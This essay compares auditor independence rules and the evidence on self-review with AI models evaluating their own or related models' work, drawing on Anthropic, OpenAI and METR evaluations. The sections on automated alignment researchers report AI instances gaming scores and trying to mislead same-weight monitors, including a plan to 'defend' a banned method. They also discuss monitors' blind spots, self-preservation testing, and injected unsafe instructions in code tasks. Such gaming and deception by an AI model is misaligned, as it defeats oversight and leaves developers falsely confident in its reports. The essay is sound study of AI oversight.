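Supporters of a flat ban do not trust auditors to make the judgement themselves. When the SEC relaxed some independence rules in 2020, Commissioners Lee and Crenshaw dissented, objecting that auditors would have more discretion in assessing their own independence, with a "greater risk of mistaken or inconsistent application". The same objection applies to safeguards against self-review, because the firm that valued a paying client's brand would decide whether a review by its own staff was good enough.

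A ban is also easier to enforce than safeguards. Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant in 2000, said its staff would grant no relief "where clear lines have been drawn". According to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*, an SEC official expects the agency's new audit enforcement group to pursue fundamental failures without second-guessing auditors' judgements. Such a group would find it much easier to prove that a firm kept its client's books than that a colleague's review of a valuation was too gentle.

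People who prefer to judge each case reply that a ban catches harmless work, such as valuing government bonds from published prices, and that audit firms are in short supply. In 2020 the SEC gave the example of a company whose owner, an investment fund, also owned two businesses that had bought services from the company's auditor. Under the old rules, before the company could register with the SEC, it had to replace the auditor, wait up to three years, or establish that the breach had not impaired the auditor's objectivity. Sometimes it could not replace the auditor because every other qualified firm had similar conflicts. The then SEC chairman's statement, *Promoting an Effective Auditor Independence Framework*, added that limited choice can itself harm the arm's-length relationship between a company and its auditor.

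The argument about choice is strongest for connected companies, where a breach can arise from work that has no bearing on the accounts under audit. It is weaker for the food company, which can have its brand valued by a specialist that does no audits. Under the ban, audit firms can still sell valuations to companies they do not audit. But a multinational may need one of the four largest firms as its auditor, and if it buys consulting from the other three, it may be unable to change auditors without first ending a large contract. Hohl said in June 2026 that directors of one company had told him independence rules left them no choice of auditor.

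By contrast, a comment that the law firm Cohen Milstein published on its website argues that the conflict rules "need to be strengthened, not watered down", partly because the big firms now do so much consulting for companies related to their audit clients. On this view, unconflicted auditors are in short supply because of the services the firms chose to sell.

Even under a flat ban, a firm must decide whether a service might create a self-review threat, and a firm that wants the work may decide that it does not. But the answer depends mostly on where the results will go and what the audit team will examine, and a board or a regulator can check both. It is much harder to check whether a colleague was sceptical enough, so the ban is the better rule when the people who rely on the audit cannot question the auditor themselves.

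## How reviewing their own work affects human auditors

The bans are based on the assumption that people judge their own work less well than other people's. Researchers have tested this by giving auditors tasks and by studying the accounts of companies that buy non-audit services from their auditors. Few of these studies separate the effect of self-review from other things that might sway an auditor.

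### Why a valuer might miss his own mistake

Suppose the valuer who chose the 4 per cent royalty rate for the biscuit brand later has to check the $40m valuation himself, and better evidence would have supported 3 per cent. He could miss the error for any of three reasons:

- Commitment: he has told his colleagues and the client that 4 per cent is right, so he demands stronger evidence against it than he would if a stranger had chosen it.
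- Selective memory: he studied a dozen licensing deals for similar brands, and he remembers the ones at 4 per cent better than the ones at 3.
- A gap in knowledge: he never learned that supermarkets' own-label biscuits were pushing royalties down, so he overlooks this when he values the brand and again when he checks the value.

Commitment and selective memory both bias a valuer towards his original figure. A gap in knowledge does not, but it would affect even an honest and self-critical valuer. It is also harder to fix by changing the reviewer. A colleague who has never seen the valuation has no commitment to it and nothing to misremember, but if the same firm trained both men, he may not know about the supermarkets either. This would be a common-cause miss, a fault that two reviewers overlook for the same reason.

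These explanations are hard to separate by experiment. If auditors choose a royalty rate and later defend it, they may be protecting their choice, or they may still believe the reasoning that led them to it. Researchers could assign the rate at random, but then it would hardly be the auditors' own. Authorship is easier to vary with language models, which can judge the same text with or without a record of having written it.

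### Experiments with auditors

Companies sometimes ask internal auditors to help design controls, such as approval steps for payments, that the same auditors may later have to assess. In *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*, Church and Schneider tested whether this made auditors reluctant to find fault with the system, as research on decision-making had suggested. They found that internal auditors who had helped design a system stayed objective.

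This result is evidence against commitment as a general explanation. Still, helping to design a system may commit a person less than signing a valuation does, and one study cannot rule out a small effect. The twelve-month rule for internal auditors is more cautious than this result would suggest.

*Auditors' memory of internal control information* (2006) tested audit seniors, who are experienced staff below the rank of manager. Some completed a questionnaire about a company's internal controls, while others reviewed a questionnaire that somebody else had completed. Those who completed it remembered more of both the strengths and the weaknesses. If doing the work had made their memory selective, they should have remembered mainly the strengths. However, they had not designed the controls, so they had no reason to prefer good news. The experiment is better evidence that doing a job improves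 memory than that memory stays fair once a person has something to defend.

*The impact of audit reforms on objectivity* reports two experiments in which auditors judged how likely inventory was to be obsolete while advising either the buyer or the seller in a company takeover. A higher estimate helps the buyer, who can then offer less. External auditors were objective whichever side they advised, but internal auditors rated obsolescence as more likely when they worked for the buyer. These experiments concern advocacy more than self-review, since the auditors were judging a company's goods and not their own earlier work. But they suggest that a finding about internal auditors may not hold for external ones, which is a reason to be careful with Church and Schneider's result too.

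A common remedy for self-review is to have a colleague check the work, but a reviewer who has never met a client can pick up the colleague's feelings about it from the file. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an online study in which some reviewers read that the auditor who prepared the work found the client's controller, its senior accountant, extremely pleasant, while others read that the auditor found him arrogant and condescending. This difference could lead reviewers to make widely different recommendations.

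In *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process*, Harding, Hughes and Trotman (2005) found that reviewers of audit working papers were also overconfident in their judgements about errors. An overconfident reviewer might be right only 70 per cent of the time when he claims to be 90 per cent sure. Senior auditors were no better calibrated than more junior staff, so a firm cannot count on a more experienced reviewer to solve this problem.

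### Faults that more checking does not find

Some accounting estimates are wrong because the process that produced them left something out. Suppose the food company estimates its bad debts from a list of overdue customers that omits everyone who buys through its new website. An auditor who doubts the estimate might test sixty customers on the list instead of thirty, but he would still learn nothing about the website customers.

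*How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* examines whether auditors recognise that reviewing more of a biased process is not enough, and which other tests they choose. This matters in practice because inspectors frequently trace audit errors in estimates to auditors' overreliance on clients' incomplete or inaccurate processes.

In that research, the process belongs to the client's managers. The problem would be worse if the audit firm had designed it, because whoever forgot the website customers when drawing up the list would probably forget them again when testing it, even without vanity or dishonesty.

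Auditors also overlook things they know. In a field experiment reported in *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*, 73 auditors looked for weaknesses in the design of internal controls. Those who completed a questionnaire correctly identified more weaknesses than those who wrote a description in their own words, though the effect depended on their experience evaluating controls. The researchers took this to mean that the questions brought out knowledge the auditors already had. *A Comparison of Judgement, Skills, and Prompting Effects* likewise found that prompting had a significant effect in all three groups it tested, which included auditors and systems analysts.

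A list of questions can therefore close part of the gap without a change of reviewer. It helps only with faults its writer thought of, so the valuer's firm would gain more from a list written outside the firm.

### The case for doing both jobs

Audit firms and their supporters argue that doing other work for a client makes them better auditors, an effect researchers call knowledge spillover. For example, the valuers who priced the biscuit brand may know that a large supermarket is about to stop selling it, and the audit team could use this to judge whether the biscuits in the warehouse will sell.

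*The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) starts from the economist DeAngelo's definition of audit quality as the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both discover a material misstatement and report it. Under this definition, the benefit of consulting for a client could hide a harm. Suppose an auditor who does no other work for a client has a 60 per cent chance of discovering a serious error and a 95 per cent chance of reporting it once discovered. The probability of both is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57 per cent. If consulting raises the first figure to 70 per cent and lowers the second to 80, the result is 56 per cent. An outsider would see almost no change, although the auditor had become better informed and less honest.

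Self-review harms the audit of the figures the firm prepared. A firm that has valued a client's brand may be better at checking the inventory and worse at checking the brand's value. A measure of the whole audit could improve while a $10m error in the brand's value stayed in the accounts.

Before the SEC adopted its 2000 rule, a panel that included Palmrose and Saul examined a large sample of American audits and found no evidence that non-audit services had impaired them. The panel concluded that these services had made the audit more effective in about a quarter of the engagements where the audit firm also provided them. At the SEC's hearings, some forensic auditors, who investigate suspected fraud, testified that certain frauds might have been discovered or prevented if the auditors had also done other work for the client or had talked more to colleagues who did.

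This is real evidence for spillover, but it comes largely from people close to the profession, which financed most of the committees and panels of that period. The panel's failure to find harm also offers only limited reassurance, because an audit file records what the team noticed, and a later reader may struggle to find an error the team missed.

The experiments give the argument mixed support. The seniors who filled in the questionnaire remembered more than those who reviewed one, which suggests that an audit team would learn less from reading another firm's valuation than from doing its own. But *A Comparison of Judgement, Skills, and Prompting Effects* tested the claim that internal auditors should help develop computer systems because they are especially skilled at evaluating controls, and found no consistent differences between the groups. Familiarity with a particular client may matter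 more than any general auditing skill.

Knowledge of a client can also give the auditor more to lose. Suppose an audit costs the current firm $1m a year, and a new firm would have to spend another $300,000 in its first year learning the business. The current firm can charge $1.2m and still be cheaper, earning a profit of $200,000 a year that it would lose if the client dismissed it. If consulting teaches the firm enough to cut its audit costs by $100,000 and the fee stays the same, that profit rises to $300,000. DeAngelo argued that expected profits of this kind weaken an auditor's incentive to be independent, so the same knowledge can help an auditor find an error and make the auditor less willing to report it.

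### What company records show

Outsiders cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so researchers look for signs of it in published accounts and audit opinions. Many study accruals, the entries that record income or costs before or after the cash changes hands. They estimate the accruals that a similar company would normally report and treat the rest as abnormal. If accruals would normally add $5m to a company's profit but add $9m instead, the extra $4m may mean that its managers are inflating profits and its auditor is letting them.

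Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reported in 2002 that companies paying more for non-audit services had more abnormal accruals that raised profits and were more likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. According to *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a later analysis pooling the results of many studies, the drafters of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act relied on this finding.

At least three later papers challenged the original paper. Francis, another accounting researcher, saw the dispute as partly political. He wrote in 2004 that leading journals do not usually publish replications or studies that find no effect, but had done so here, and that the original paper had upset the accounting establishment. A year later he and DeFond concluded that the overwhelming majority of the research had found no compelling evidence that non-audit fees impaired independence. The politics Francis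 suspected might explain why journals published the challenges, but that does not show the challenges were wrong.

*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* combined the studies and found that higher fees went with lower quality, but the correlation was only 0.02. In a simple linear relationship, that would account for 0.04 per cent of the variation between companies. The studies measured quality in several ways, and some of these measures, taken separately, gave clearer signs of harm, including more manipulation of profits and fewer warnings from auditors that a company might not survive.

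Accruals are a doubtful measure, because researchers disagree on how to estimate the normal amount and managers can use unusual accruals honestly, for instance to signal expected growth. Other researchers have examined whether auditors who earn more from non-audit services are less willing to criticise a client's accounts in their opinions. Quick and colleagues list fourteen such studies. In six of them, higher fees went with fewer critical opinions. Six found no significant effect, one found a weak effect in the opposite direction, and one, from Spain, had results that varied by service.

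If fees had no connection with auditors' opinions, fourteen studies would probably produce only about one significant result by chance. Six results in the same direction are hard to dismiss, but they do not prove that fees made auditors lenient. Companies choose whether to buy consulting from their auditor, and those that do may differ in other ways. Quick and colleagues also point out that a clean opinion is a bad sign only if the accounts are wrong, and that consulting may have corrected a client's problems before the audit. Critical opinions are also rare, so a few cases can change a result.

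The full review covers 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. It concludes that the research does not clearly show that non-audit services harm the actual quality of audits, and that tax work appears to cause fewer problems than other consulting. This is a fair summary of the literature as a whole, but the studies of audit opinions give more reason for concern.

### Why fees are a poor measure of self-review

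Almost all this research measures how much a company paid its auditor, and fees are a poor measure of self-review. Suppose two companies each pay their auditors $2m for other work. One buys training courses for its sales staff, and the other buys valuations that go into its accounts. Both audit firms have the same money at stake, but only the second has to check its own figures. The biscuit maker's valuation might have cost $50,000 and put a $10m error in the accounts, but it would look trivial in a study based on fees.

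Researchers also disagree on how to measure the fees. Frankel and his colleagues used non-audit fees as a share of the auditor's total fees. By this measure, a firm that earns $1m from an audit and $1m from consulting depends more on its client than one that earns $10m and $5m, although the second firm has far more to lose. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* argues that total fees would be a better measure of financial dependence. Total fees would not measure self-review any better, since they also include the audit fee.

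Some studies split fees by type of service, which helps a little to separate self-review from self-interest. In the Spanish study, clients that paid more for tax work received critical opinions more often in the same year, but clients that later paid more for tax work had received them less often. If auditors were reluctant to criticise their own tax work, the effect should appear after they had done it. A link with future work looks more like self-interest, because auditors may be lenient with a client that is about to hire them, or clients may reward auditors who were lenient.

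American companies began publishing the fees they paid auditors for non-audit services under the SEC's 2000 rule, but in 2002 Congress banned the services most likely to cause self-review. Researchers therefore also had only a short period in which to study those services using published fees. An earlier disclosure rule had lasted from 1978 to 1982. Only five of the 124 studies that Quick and colleagues reviewed date from before 2000, because in most countries the fees were private. Later American studies cover companies that are barred from buying valuations or bookkeeping from their auditors. If those studies find little harm, that may be because the ban removed the harmful services and left harmless ones.

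It would also be hard to isolate the effect of self-review by comparing European companies before and after 2016, because the European Union introduced its list of forbidden services together with its cap on fees for the permitted ones. An improvement in audits could come from less self-review, from auditors having less money at stake, or from both.

### Measured bias and appearance

The evidence is stronger for an effect on perception. Quick and colleagues found that most studies of perceived audit quality show it is lower when auditors also sell other services. One way to measure perception is by how much a company's share price moves when it reports its profit, because investors who distrust the audit should react less.

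People's doubts about an auditor's independence depend partly on how the firm arranges the work. *The Effects of Internal Audit Outsourcing on Perceived External Auditor Independence* examined how users of accounts regard an auditor who also carries out the client's internal audit, and whether they approve loans to the client. The results supported allowing the work as long as the auditor performed no management functions and the firm used separate staff for each job. American law now forbids auditors from doing this work for listed clients, even with separate staff. This study of perceptions would justify safeguards, but not the ban.

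Opponents of the SEC's rule doubted that the public was very concerned about auditors' independence. Palmrose and Saul mention a survey commissioned by the Independence Standards Board, which the SEC and the profession had set up in 1997, in which the vast majority of respondents saw no real problem with it. They also accused the SEC of using fee disclosure to spread the idea that large consulting fees signal a lack of independence. If they are right, some of the distrust that researchers later measured may have come from the SEC's own warnings. But a company may still pay more to raise money if investors distrust its accounts, whatever the reason.

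In *Threats and Safeguards in the Determination of Auditor Independence* (2002), Allen, a former chair of the Independence Standards Board, and Siegel, its former executive director, argue that independence is valuable only as a means to objective audits. They wanted regulators to weigh independence against other aims, such as the auditor's expert knowledge of the client, and to accept that perfect independence is impossible while clients pay their auditors.

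The measured evidence for banning self-review is thin. Church and Schneider tested directly for self-review bias and did not find it, and studies of fees cannot distinguish it from self-interest. When the SEC proposed its rule, it conceded that it lacked proof of harm but argued that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". The gap in knowledge is the most plausible of the three mechanisms, but a ban helps with it only if the new valuer knows something that the old one did not.

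Common sense is weak evidence that most auditors are biased about their own work, but it better supports a rule about appearances. Even if an experiment showed that nine in ten auditors judged their own valuations fairly, a shareholder in the food company could not tell whether its auditor was one of them.

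## What counts as an AI system's own work

IESBA counts work by anyone in an audit firm as the auditor's own, and outsiders can apply this rule because a firm has a legal boundary. An AI model has no such boundary. Its own work could be defined in at least five ways, and the definition determines whether a check by a model counts as self-review.

Suppose a furniture maker asks a model to write a program that calculates overtime pay. The request does not mention public holidays, so the model treats them as ordinary days, although the staff's contracts entitle them to double pay on those days. The company wants the program reviewed before payday.

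### Five places to draw the line

The quickest check is to ask the same instance in the same conversation. This is the clearest case of a model reviewing its own work, because its context still holds the request, the decision about holidays and perhaps a sentence defending that decision. But the check can simply be part of doing the work, as when a valuer goes over his arithmetic before he signs. It becomes a self-review problem when the company, or anyone it pays, treats it as a second opinion.

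The company could instead open a new session and paste in the program. This instance could be called a different reviewer because it has no record of the decision about holidays, and so no earlier statement to defend. But it has the same weights that produced the decision. Given the same gap in the request, it may well fill it in the same way, just as a valuer who had lost his memory might choose 4 per cent again. IESBA's definition depends on who did the earlier work and does not require the reviewer to remember it.

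*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an AI auditor from 0 to 3 by the components it shares with the system it audits, such as the model, safety filters, software tools and hosting. An auditor with the same model version and surrounding components gets 0, even with a fresh context. One from a different model family and vendor, with different tools, gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if it shares no trained component with the system it audits.

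Work by an earlier or later version of the model is harder to classify. Successive versions usually share much of their data and methods, and a developer may produce the new one by training the old one further. But developers release new versions partly to correct faults, and the next version may check for public holidays where the last one didn't. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a different version a 1 in their table, but elsewhere they give 0 to a model that audits invoices drafted by "its own family", perhaps meaning the same version. The apparent inconsistency is understandable, because developers choose the version numbers, and outsiders can infer little from them about how much changed. To deal with this, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade at 1 whenever a developer withholds a model's ancestry, on the principle that "unknown is not independent".

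Another developer may also have trained its model on the first model's outputs, a practice called distillation. If the second model learned from thousands of payroll programs that the first one wrote, it may have picked up the same treatment of holidays, even though the two companies are unconnected. This is a good reason to count the first model's work as the second's own. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public changes to code on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Any company that trains a model on recent public code is therefore training partly on Claude's output. A rule that disqualified all such models would leave hardly any reviewers, so it would have to be limited to deliberate distillation, which a developer knows about and can disclose.

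The broadest definition of a system's own work includes the work of every model from the same developer, and it is the closest to the auditing rule. Outsiders can easily check who developed a model, and all of a developer's models serve a company with a stake in the result. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) defend this definition by comparing AI companies that evaluate their own products with companies that audit their own accounts. They write that the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity, however careful the evaluation. Several of them work at Forum AI, which builds independent evaluations, so they also have a stake in the argument.

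The remedy that Goldfarb and colleagues propose still uses language models as judges, after adjusting them until they agree with human experts. They therefore treat independence as a matter of who runs the evaluation and whose standards it applies, and much less of which model the judge comes from. Ghanem and Al-Bander give one grade for who controls the auditor and a separate one for what the auditor has in common with the system it audits.

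I find it hard to see how one line could cover both common ownership and shared weights. Two software companies might each sell a code-checking service that runs on the same developer's model. A rule about firms would treat them as independent, but if one checks the other's code, the same model may have both written and reviewed it. Conversely, a developer might own a small model that it trained years ago on different data. That model may share very little with the developer's latest one, but the company would still profit if it judged the latest one favorably.

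The Next Web reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code and that human review has become the bottleneck. Under the developer-wide line, which counts every Claude model's work as Claude's own, almost any review of that code by a Claude model is self-review, and there are too few human reviewers to take over.

An AI system's own work should include anything produced by its model family or by a model deliberately trained on that family's outputs when the worry is self-review, and anything from the same developer when the worry is self-interest. An outsider who cannot find out a model's ancestry has to use the developer as the boundary in both cases. This is little trouble for the furniture maker, which can paste the program into another company's model. But a developer checking its own code has to choose between refusing the work and finding an adequate safeguard, much like the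 choice IESBA gives audit firms with smaller clients.

### Four tasks under the two-part test

Whose work is being assessed is only one part of IESBA's two-part test. The table applies both parts to four tasks that people give to models, counting work by anything in a model's family as the model's own.

| Task | Does the model's earlier work enter the thing it judges? | Will it evaluate or rely on that work? | Closest threat |
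|---|---|---|---|
| Judging code or text it wrote | Yes | Yes | Self-review |
| Judging a training run for which it generated data or grades | Yes, through the new model's weights | Yes | Self-review |
| Reporting its own flaws | Not usually | No | Self-interest |
| Judging its fitness for continued use | Not usually | No | Self-interest |

The overtime program is an example of the first task. For the second, suppose a developer wants its next model to stop agreeing with customers who are wrong. An existing model writes ten thousand sample conversations and grades the new model's attempts, and training pushes the new model towards responses with higher grades. The existing model classifies uncorrected wrong dates as harmless, so it never lowers a grade for them. When the developer then uses the same model to check whether the training worked, it finds no problem with the new model's failure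 to correct wrong dates. Its grades became part of the new model's weights, much as the $40m became part of the food company's accounts.

A developer can lower this threat without changing the model by having it generate the data and letting something else judge it. For example, the developer could write two hundred questions with known answers before training begins. The model's work still enters the new weights, but the model no longer evaluates that work, so the second part of the test is not met.

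When a model reports its own flaws, it is what is being examined. If someone asks whether it tends to invent references, it has no earlier judgement on the matter to defend. It is like a finance director asked by an auditor about weaknesses in her department. Her answer may be useful, but self-interest may make it flattering.

A model's report on itself can be biased even if the model has no interests. It may have none, since it earns no salary and owns no shares, and nobody has shown that it minds what people think of it. But if raters preferred confident answers, training can give a model a steady tendency to describe itself favourably, and its report would then mislead a reader as much as one from a person with a motive. The developer, which chose the training, certainly has an interest. If a candid answer would lose it customers, it faces an ordinary self-interest threat, whatever happens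 inside its model.

There is also a dispute about whether self-review is really absent. If somebody hands the model a hundred of its past answers and asks what is wrong with them, it is judging text it wrote, which is the first task again. The classification also changes if an earlier version generated the model's training data. On the family line, a question about flaws that came from this data is partly a question about the family's work. The distinction in the table is therefore clearest when the model answers a general question about itself, with no record of its past work in front of it.

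The stakes are higher when a model is asked whether it should stay in use. An insurer might ask the model handling its claims whether to keep it or switch to a competitor's. An accountant asked whether his client should reappoint him would have an obvious conflict of interest, but it is unsettled whether the model has one. Its instances end with every session, and it may readily recommend a competitor. Still, when Anthropic tested its own and a rival's models in 2025, it looked for self-preservation among other tendencies. A model could also be biased against itself, since one trained to be modest might persuade the insurer to replace a system that works.

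In the insurer's case too, part of the task can become self-review if the model supports its recommendation with its own decisions on last year's claims. The insurer then has to deal with both threats.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Cases from developers' practice rarely fit a single row of the table. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to give the public, governments and outside experts a better view of AI companies.

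Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic put more than 90 per cent of the work at AL3 or above and 26 per cent at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent at AL4 in February. It found no area at AL5.

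Claude produced the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them under 542 headings, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude rater assigned the level.

One Claude model's account of the work went into the index, and another Claude model relied on that account to give a rating. That meets both parts of the test, so this step is self-review within the family. Claude probably also wrote some of the records, since it takes part in so much of the work. But the rater was assessing who did the work, not how good it was, and in that respect the index is closer to a report by the model on itself.

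The line between AL3 and AL4 leaves a lot to judgement. For example, an engineer may give a one-paragraph instruction and then step in three times before the task is finished. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 tasks in every 100 clearly belong at AL4 and 30 more are borderline like this one. A rater that puts 6 of the 30 at AL4 reports 26 per cent, and a rater that puts half of them there reports 35. The rise since February is more reliable than the level, because a rater with a consistent bias would shift both figures. But that bias could still distort the rise if many tasks moved from well below the border to just beside it.

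It is unclear whether Anthropic would prefer the figure to be high or low. A high figure advertises Claude's ability and supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development, while a low one would reassure regulators. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself named the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a risk. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor figures like these.

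### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had instances of Claude Opus 4.8 do alignment research, work that people usually do to make models behave as their developers intend. Five instances at a time worked on one fault, such as flattery or deception, in a small model from another developer. Each instance proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it for scoring. It then started the next round in a new session.

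The sessions were only partly fresh, because a memory file carried over what the instance had tried and how it had scored, and all five instances could read one another's results. An instance can therefore start with a fresh context without being a fresh reviewer. If it opens a file of its own earlier conclusions, it is somewhere between the new session and the old conversation in the overtime example.

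Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the work. One monitor read the code before each run and rejected it if, for instance, the method used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the write-up. After the runs, a monitor scanned the full logs for cheating, and Opus 4.8 read every flagged log to confirm the cheating. This is self-review in the strict sense, by different instances with the same weights, because the monitors had to evaluate the code that determined the results.

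The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, as cheating. Most of these reran an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. In eight cases the instance tried to mislead the reviewer, and one wrote of a banned plan that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". That Opus 4.8 caught these attempts is evidence that review by the same weights has some value. But the 2.4 per cent counts only the cheating that one Claude instance noticed in another, so it may understate the true rate. If the monitors caught 60 per cent of the cheating, there were about 65 cases and the true rate was about 4 per cent. Chen and colleagues add that the instances were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluation.

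The main results are better supported than the cheating rate. The experimenters chose the tests in advance and used the operating system to block the automated researchers' access to one of them. A separate program did the scoring. Some tests have fixed right answers, but others use a language model to grade free-form replies. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Each write-up was also frozen before its result was known, so the instance could not change its reasons afterwards. Because Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, an outsider can rerun the scoring without trusting Claude or Anthropic.

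Another experiment was closer to a developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8, testing more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic used the audit to judge whether the training had worked. Asking Sonnet 5 instead would have been self-review of a training run. But Sonnet 5 had been improving its data against that same audit, so the 65 per cent partly measured how well it had learned to satisfy the audit.

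Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, even without sabotage, automated research that no fixed test can score could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor models notice. A developer could then be falsely confident that its next model is safe. Chen and colleagues accept this point about such research and claim only to have handled faults that existing tests can measure. Their safeguard is therefore least available for the research that no fixed test can score, where a developer would most need it.

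### Tests that a model writes and marks

A developer may also use a model to build the tests that the same model has to pass. Anthropic calls its version an auditing agent and introduced it in the system card for Claude 4, a published document on the new model's abilities and risks. The agent invents a situation, plays a user and talks to the model under test, sometimes for dozens of turns.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic used the agent when it and OpenAI tested each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. The agent ran on a variant of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Claude Opus 4 then scored about a thousand conversations of 32 turns each and another 250 of 80 turns. Anthropic ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet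 4.

When Claude Opus 4 was under test, models with nearly identical weights wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers. This is the first of the four tasks, with a fresh instance as reviewer. When an OpenAI model was under test, the answers were not Claude's, but Claude still wrote half of each conversation. If the agent set up a scene badly, the judge had to allow for a closely related model's mistake to grade the OpenAI model fairly.

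Bowman and colleagues hid each model's identity from the judge, apart from rare cases in which a model named itself. The scores do not look like those of a judge simply favouring its own weights. OpenAI's o3 scored as well as Anthropic's models or better. In the tests, Claude Opus 4 reported supposed wrongdoing to outsiders slightly more often than any other model, and it was one of the two models most inclined to encourage users with apparent delusions. But the scores can only show faults that Claude recognises as faults, and hiding the models' names does not change that.

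Bowman and colleagues caution that the scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, that automated scoring of long, odd conversations is not completely reliable, and that Anthropic's greater access to its own models made exact comparisons unwise. Their post is also inconsistent about OpenAI's o4-mini, which the summary ranks with o3 but a later passage puts among the weaker models. People at Anthropic read some of the conversations themselves, but this safeguard was still inside the company.

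The exchange deals with self-interest better than with self-review. OpenAI had no reason to flatter Claude, and Anthropic had none to flatter o3, but competitors have other interests. Either company might want its rival to look bad, or might go easy on a rival that was about to publish a report on it. The two showed each other their results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, as an auditor lets a client check the facts in a draft. This is sensible, but it also gave each side a chance to ask for gentler wording, and readers have to trust that neither did.

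### What outsiders made of Anthropic's evidence

When a developer asks its staff instead of its model, people make the judgement, but they still work for the developer. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the basis for this conclusion in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Opus 4.6 had scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

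The employees made this judgement, so it was not self-review by an AI. It was closer to a company asking its sales team whether the product is safe, except that these employees knew the product's weaknesses from daily use. METR (2026) objected to the quality of the evidence and did not accuse the staff of bias. It thought the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and added that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could replace any researcher.

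A survey of 16 people can show little, even if every answer is honest. If 2 of the 16 thought the model could do the job, for example, the true share among all staff might easily be 3 or 30 per cent. Replacing the survey with a Claude rater and 15,000 tasks, as the index did for a different purpose, solves the sample-size problem but reintroduces self-review.

METR later reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with far better access, including a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree about the danger and still differ, on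 the same evidence, over whether the models had crossed the threshold.

The outside review was also limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could remove any unpublished information from the text, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, and readers of an ordinary audit opinion do not see the auditor's evidence either. But PCAOB inspectors can go through an audit firm's files, and the firm's client does not edit its opinion. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible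 readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

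## Language models judging their own output

Researchers can show a language model a piece of code with and without the record of having written it, then compare the verdicts. They cannot do this with an auditor, because they cannot make him forget that he made a valuation. If the model's verdicts differ, the reason cannot be a gap in knowledge, because the weights are the same both times.

### One action in three places

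Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested judgments that companies already leave to models, such as whether a change to a program is correct or whether an action on a computer is safe. They held the action fixed and varied its place in the conversation:

- In a fresh context, the action appears in the user's message and the model rates it.
- In the same turn, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.
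- In a follow-up turn, the action stands in one of the model's earlier replies and the user then asks for a rating.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to give a better rating when the conversation presents the action as the model's own.

Khullar and colleagues refer to ten models but list eleven, all from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and none newer than August 2025. In the main code task, the models wrote patches (code changes) for real bug reports, and automated tests showed which patches worked. In a variation, the researchers added fake maintainer comments to the code that asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack, and kept only the patches in which the model complied. The computer-use tasks included phishing emails and a simulated office where the model could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

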